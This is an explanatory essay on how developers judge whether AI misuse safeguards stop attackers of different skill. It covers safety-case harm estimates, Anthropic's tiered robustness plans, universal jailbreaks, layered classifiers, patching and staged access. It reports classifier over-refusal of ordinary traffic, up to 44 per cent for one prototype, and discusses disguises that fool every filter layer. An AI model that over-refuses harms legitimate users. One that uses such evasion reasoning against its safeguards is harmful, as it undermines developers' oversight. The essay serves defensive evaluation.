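AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards it will use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retesting, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Attacker skill matters in the first step, because AISI advises developers to name the people they intend to stop. A developer can't test a requirement to "prevent malicious hacking" without knowing whether the hacker is an amateur or an intelligence agency. AISI also recommends that outsiders gather the evidence or check it.

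Developers also need to decide in advance which results would stop a release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends setting thresholds on measured effectiveness and cites the work of Clymer and colleagues as one way to do it. They describe a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The misusers they consider are novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt, so expert jailbreakers matter mainly because the novices might copy their methods.

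Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm per year as

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep going. Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making each attempt slower:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

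An attacker who asks *Q* useful questions a day needs *r*/*Q* days to get *r* answers from an unprotected model. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days to the time needed to reach the same chance of success, where *E*(*r*) comes from the curves recorded for each red teamer.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs 30 answers and can get one a day, and the time attackers keep trying before they give up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days.

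| Situation | Days needed | Share of attackers who persist |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 37% |
| Each answer takes an extra day of work | 60 | 14% |
| Attacker spends six days finding a universal jailbreak | 36 | 30% |
| Attacker copies a universal jailbreak | 30 | 37% |

A safeguard that takes attackers about 50 hours to break, but only has to be broken once, deters far fewer people than one that takes them a day for every answer. Most novices would take longer than six days to find a universal jailbreak, and might never find one, but six days may be about right for the expert whose method they copy.

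Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit, so a developer who responded within a month would be in time. They assumed the jailbreak would not change how many people attempt misuse. This seems doubtful for a jailbreak that makes the news, and a surge of new attempts would leave the developer with less time. They also acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

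Anthropic's standard for safeguards has become more explicit about who the attackers are. Its earlier policy required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. In 2025, Anthropic interpreted this to mean that safeguards had to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, but did not have to be completely effective. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

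| What a model can do | Whom the industry should be able to stop | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams | Classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones, plus red teaming, bounties and access controls |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Well-resourced teams | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
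| Automate or dramatically speed up research by top teams | Any user, including teams backed by leading states | Several goals, including internal testers who find jailbreaks better than its bounty participants do collectively |

The recommended standard rises much faster than Anthropic's own plan. From the first row to the second, the attackers grow from small teams to programmes with millions of dollars, but Anthropic promises only the same minimum strength over a wider range of requests. It also says it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had long expected high robustness against states to be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone.

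Anthropic's goal for its internal testers is unusual because it sets a standard for the testers themselves. This makes sense given the panel arithmetic, since a few excellent employees could be more useful than hundreds of volunteers. To check whether Anthropic has met the goal, someone would have to give both groups the same target and compare their results.

OpenAI has repaired what its testers found in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so how demanding that standard is depends almost entirely on who the testers are. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. A developer can argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous or, once it is, that safeguards keep the risk of misuse "tolerably low". That phrase could describe a safeguard that stops most novices or one that stops nearly everybody, so the developer still has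 to say which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop.

### Whether to design for the best attacker

The main reason to design for the best attacker is that other people can copy that attacker's methods. Anthropic considers public universal jailbreaks the most important threat to its safeguards against weapons misuse. It says that before it introduced classifiers, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. A developer who tests only against typical users may learn of a new universal jailbreak only when it becomes public.

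On the other hand, no current system has been shown to meet such a standard. Davies, whose team had broken every system it tried, said in December 2025 that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. If developers could release only models that the best attacker can't break, they might have to release none. And if every model fails the test, developers can't use the result to tell a well-protected model from a poorly protected one.

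Stricter filters also block legitimate users. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 per cent, whereas their more robust early prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. On a service with ten million requests a day, the improved classifiers would add 38,000 refusals a day, while the prototype would refuse about 4.4 million requests. Chemists and security researchers would probably be affected most, because their ordinary questions most resemble forbidden ones.

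A safeguard that stops nearly everyone is worth having even if a few people can beat it, because much everyday misuse probably comes from people who would give up long before an expert does. In Anthropic's demonstration, 339 people got at least one forbidden answer, but only four got all eight. This is only indirect evidence, since the participants were volunteers and not criminals.

Even a perfect safeguard on one model would protect the public for only a limited time. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Someone who cannot jailbreak the best closed model may only have to wait until an open one can give the same help.

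These objections are good reasons not to require an unbreakable safeguard for every release, but they do not justify ignoring the best attacker. The best attacker matters more when other people can easily reuse that attacker's method and could do a lot of harm before the developer responds.

### Making jailbreaks cost more and yield less

Developers can accept that someone will eventually break a safeguard and still make jailbreaks harder to find and less useful. Adding layers of safeguards makes them harder to find. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If the same disguise fools all three, one in ten does. Experts look for disguises that fool every layer, so adding layers usually helps less against experts than against ordinary attackers.

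Some layers can limit what an attacker gets after a jailbreak works. Anthropic runs classifiers on past conversations to find jailbreaks that the real-time guards missed. These classifiers can be slower and more powerful because no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic also pays outside firms to search forums and black markets. Once it knows about a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, though deeper weaknesses may take weeks or months to fix.

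Anthropic expects that a novice trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If someone needs 60 answers and asks for two a day, and the developer fixes the jailbreak after ten days, they will have only 20. Anthropic thinks people will usually need advice as problems arise, but is unsure whether a novice could get a good enough plan quickly and then carry it out alone.

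Staged access reduces the number of people who can attack the least restricted version. If 0.3 per cent of people can break a safeguard, releasing it to a million users exposes it to about 3,000 capable people, compared with about three for a release to 1,000 users. Vetted security specialists may be more capable than average, but the developer knows who they are. Giving them a version with fewer filters also lets the developer be stricter with the public with less harm to legitimate research. The vetted accounts then become the weak point, which is why Anthropic's contractors also watch for login keys stolen from exempt organisations.

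Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker when a little help is enough. For hacking, where one answer can be enough, early access for defenders is more useful than a quick repair, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before the public, including the best jailbreakers, gets access.
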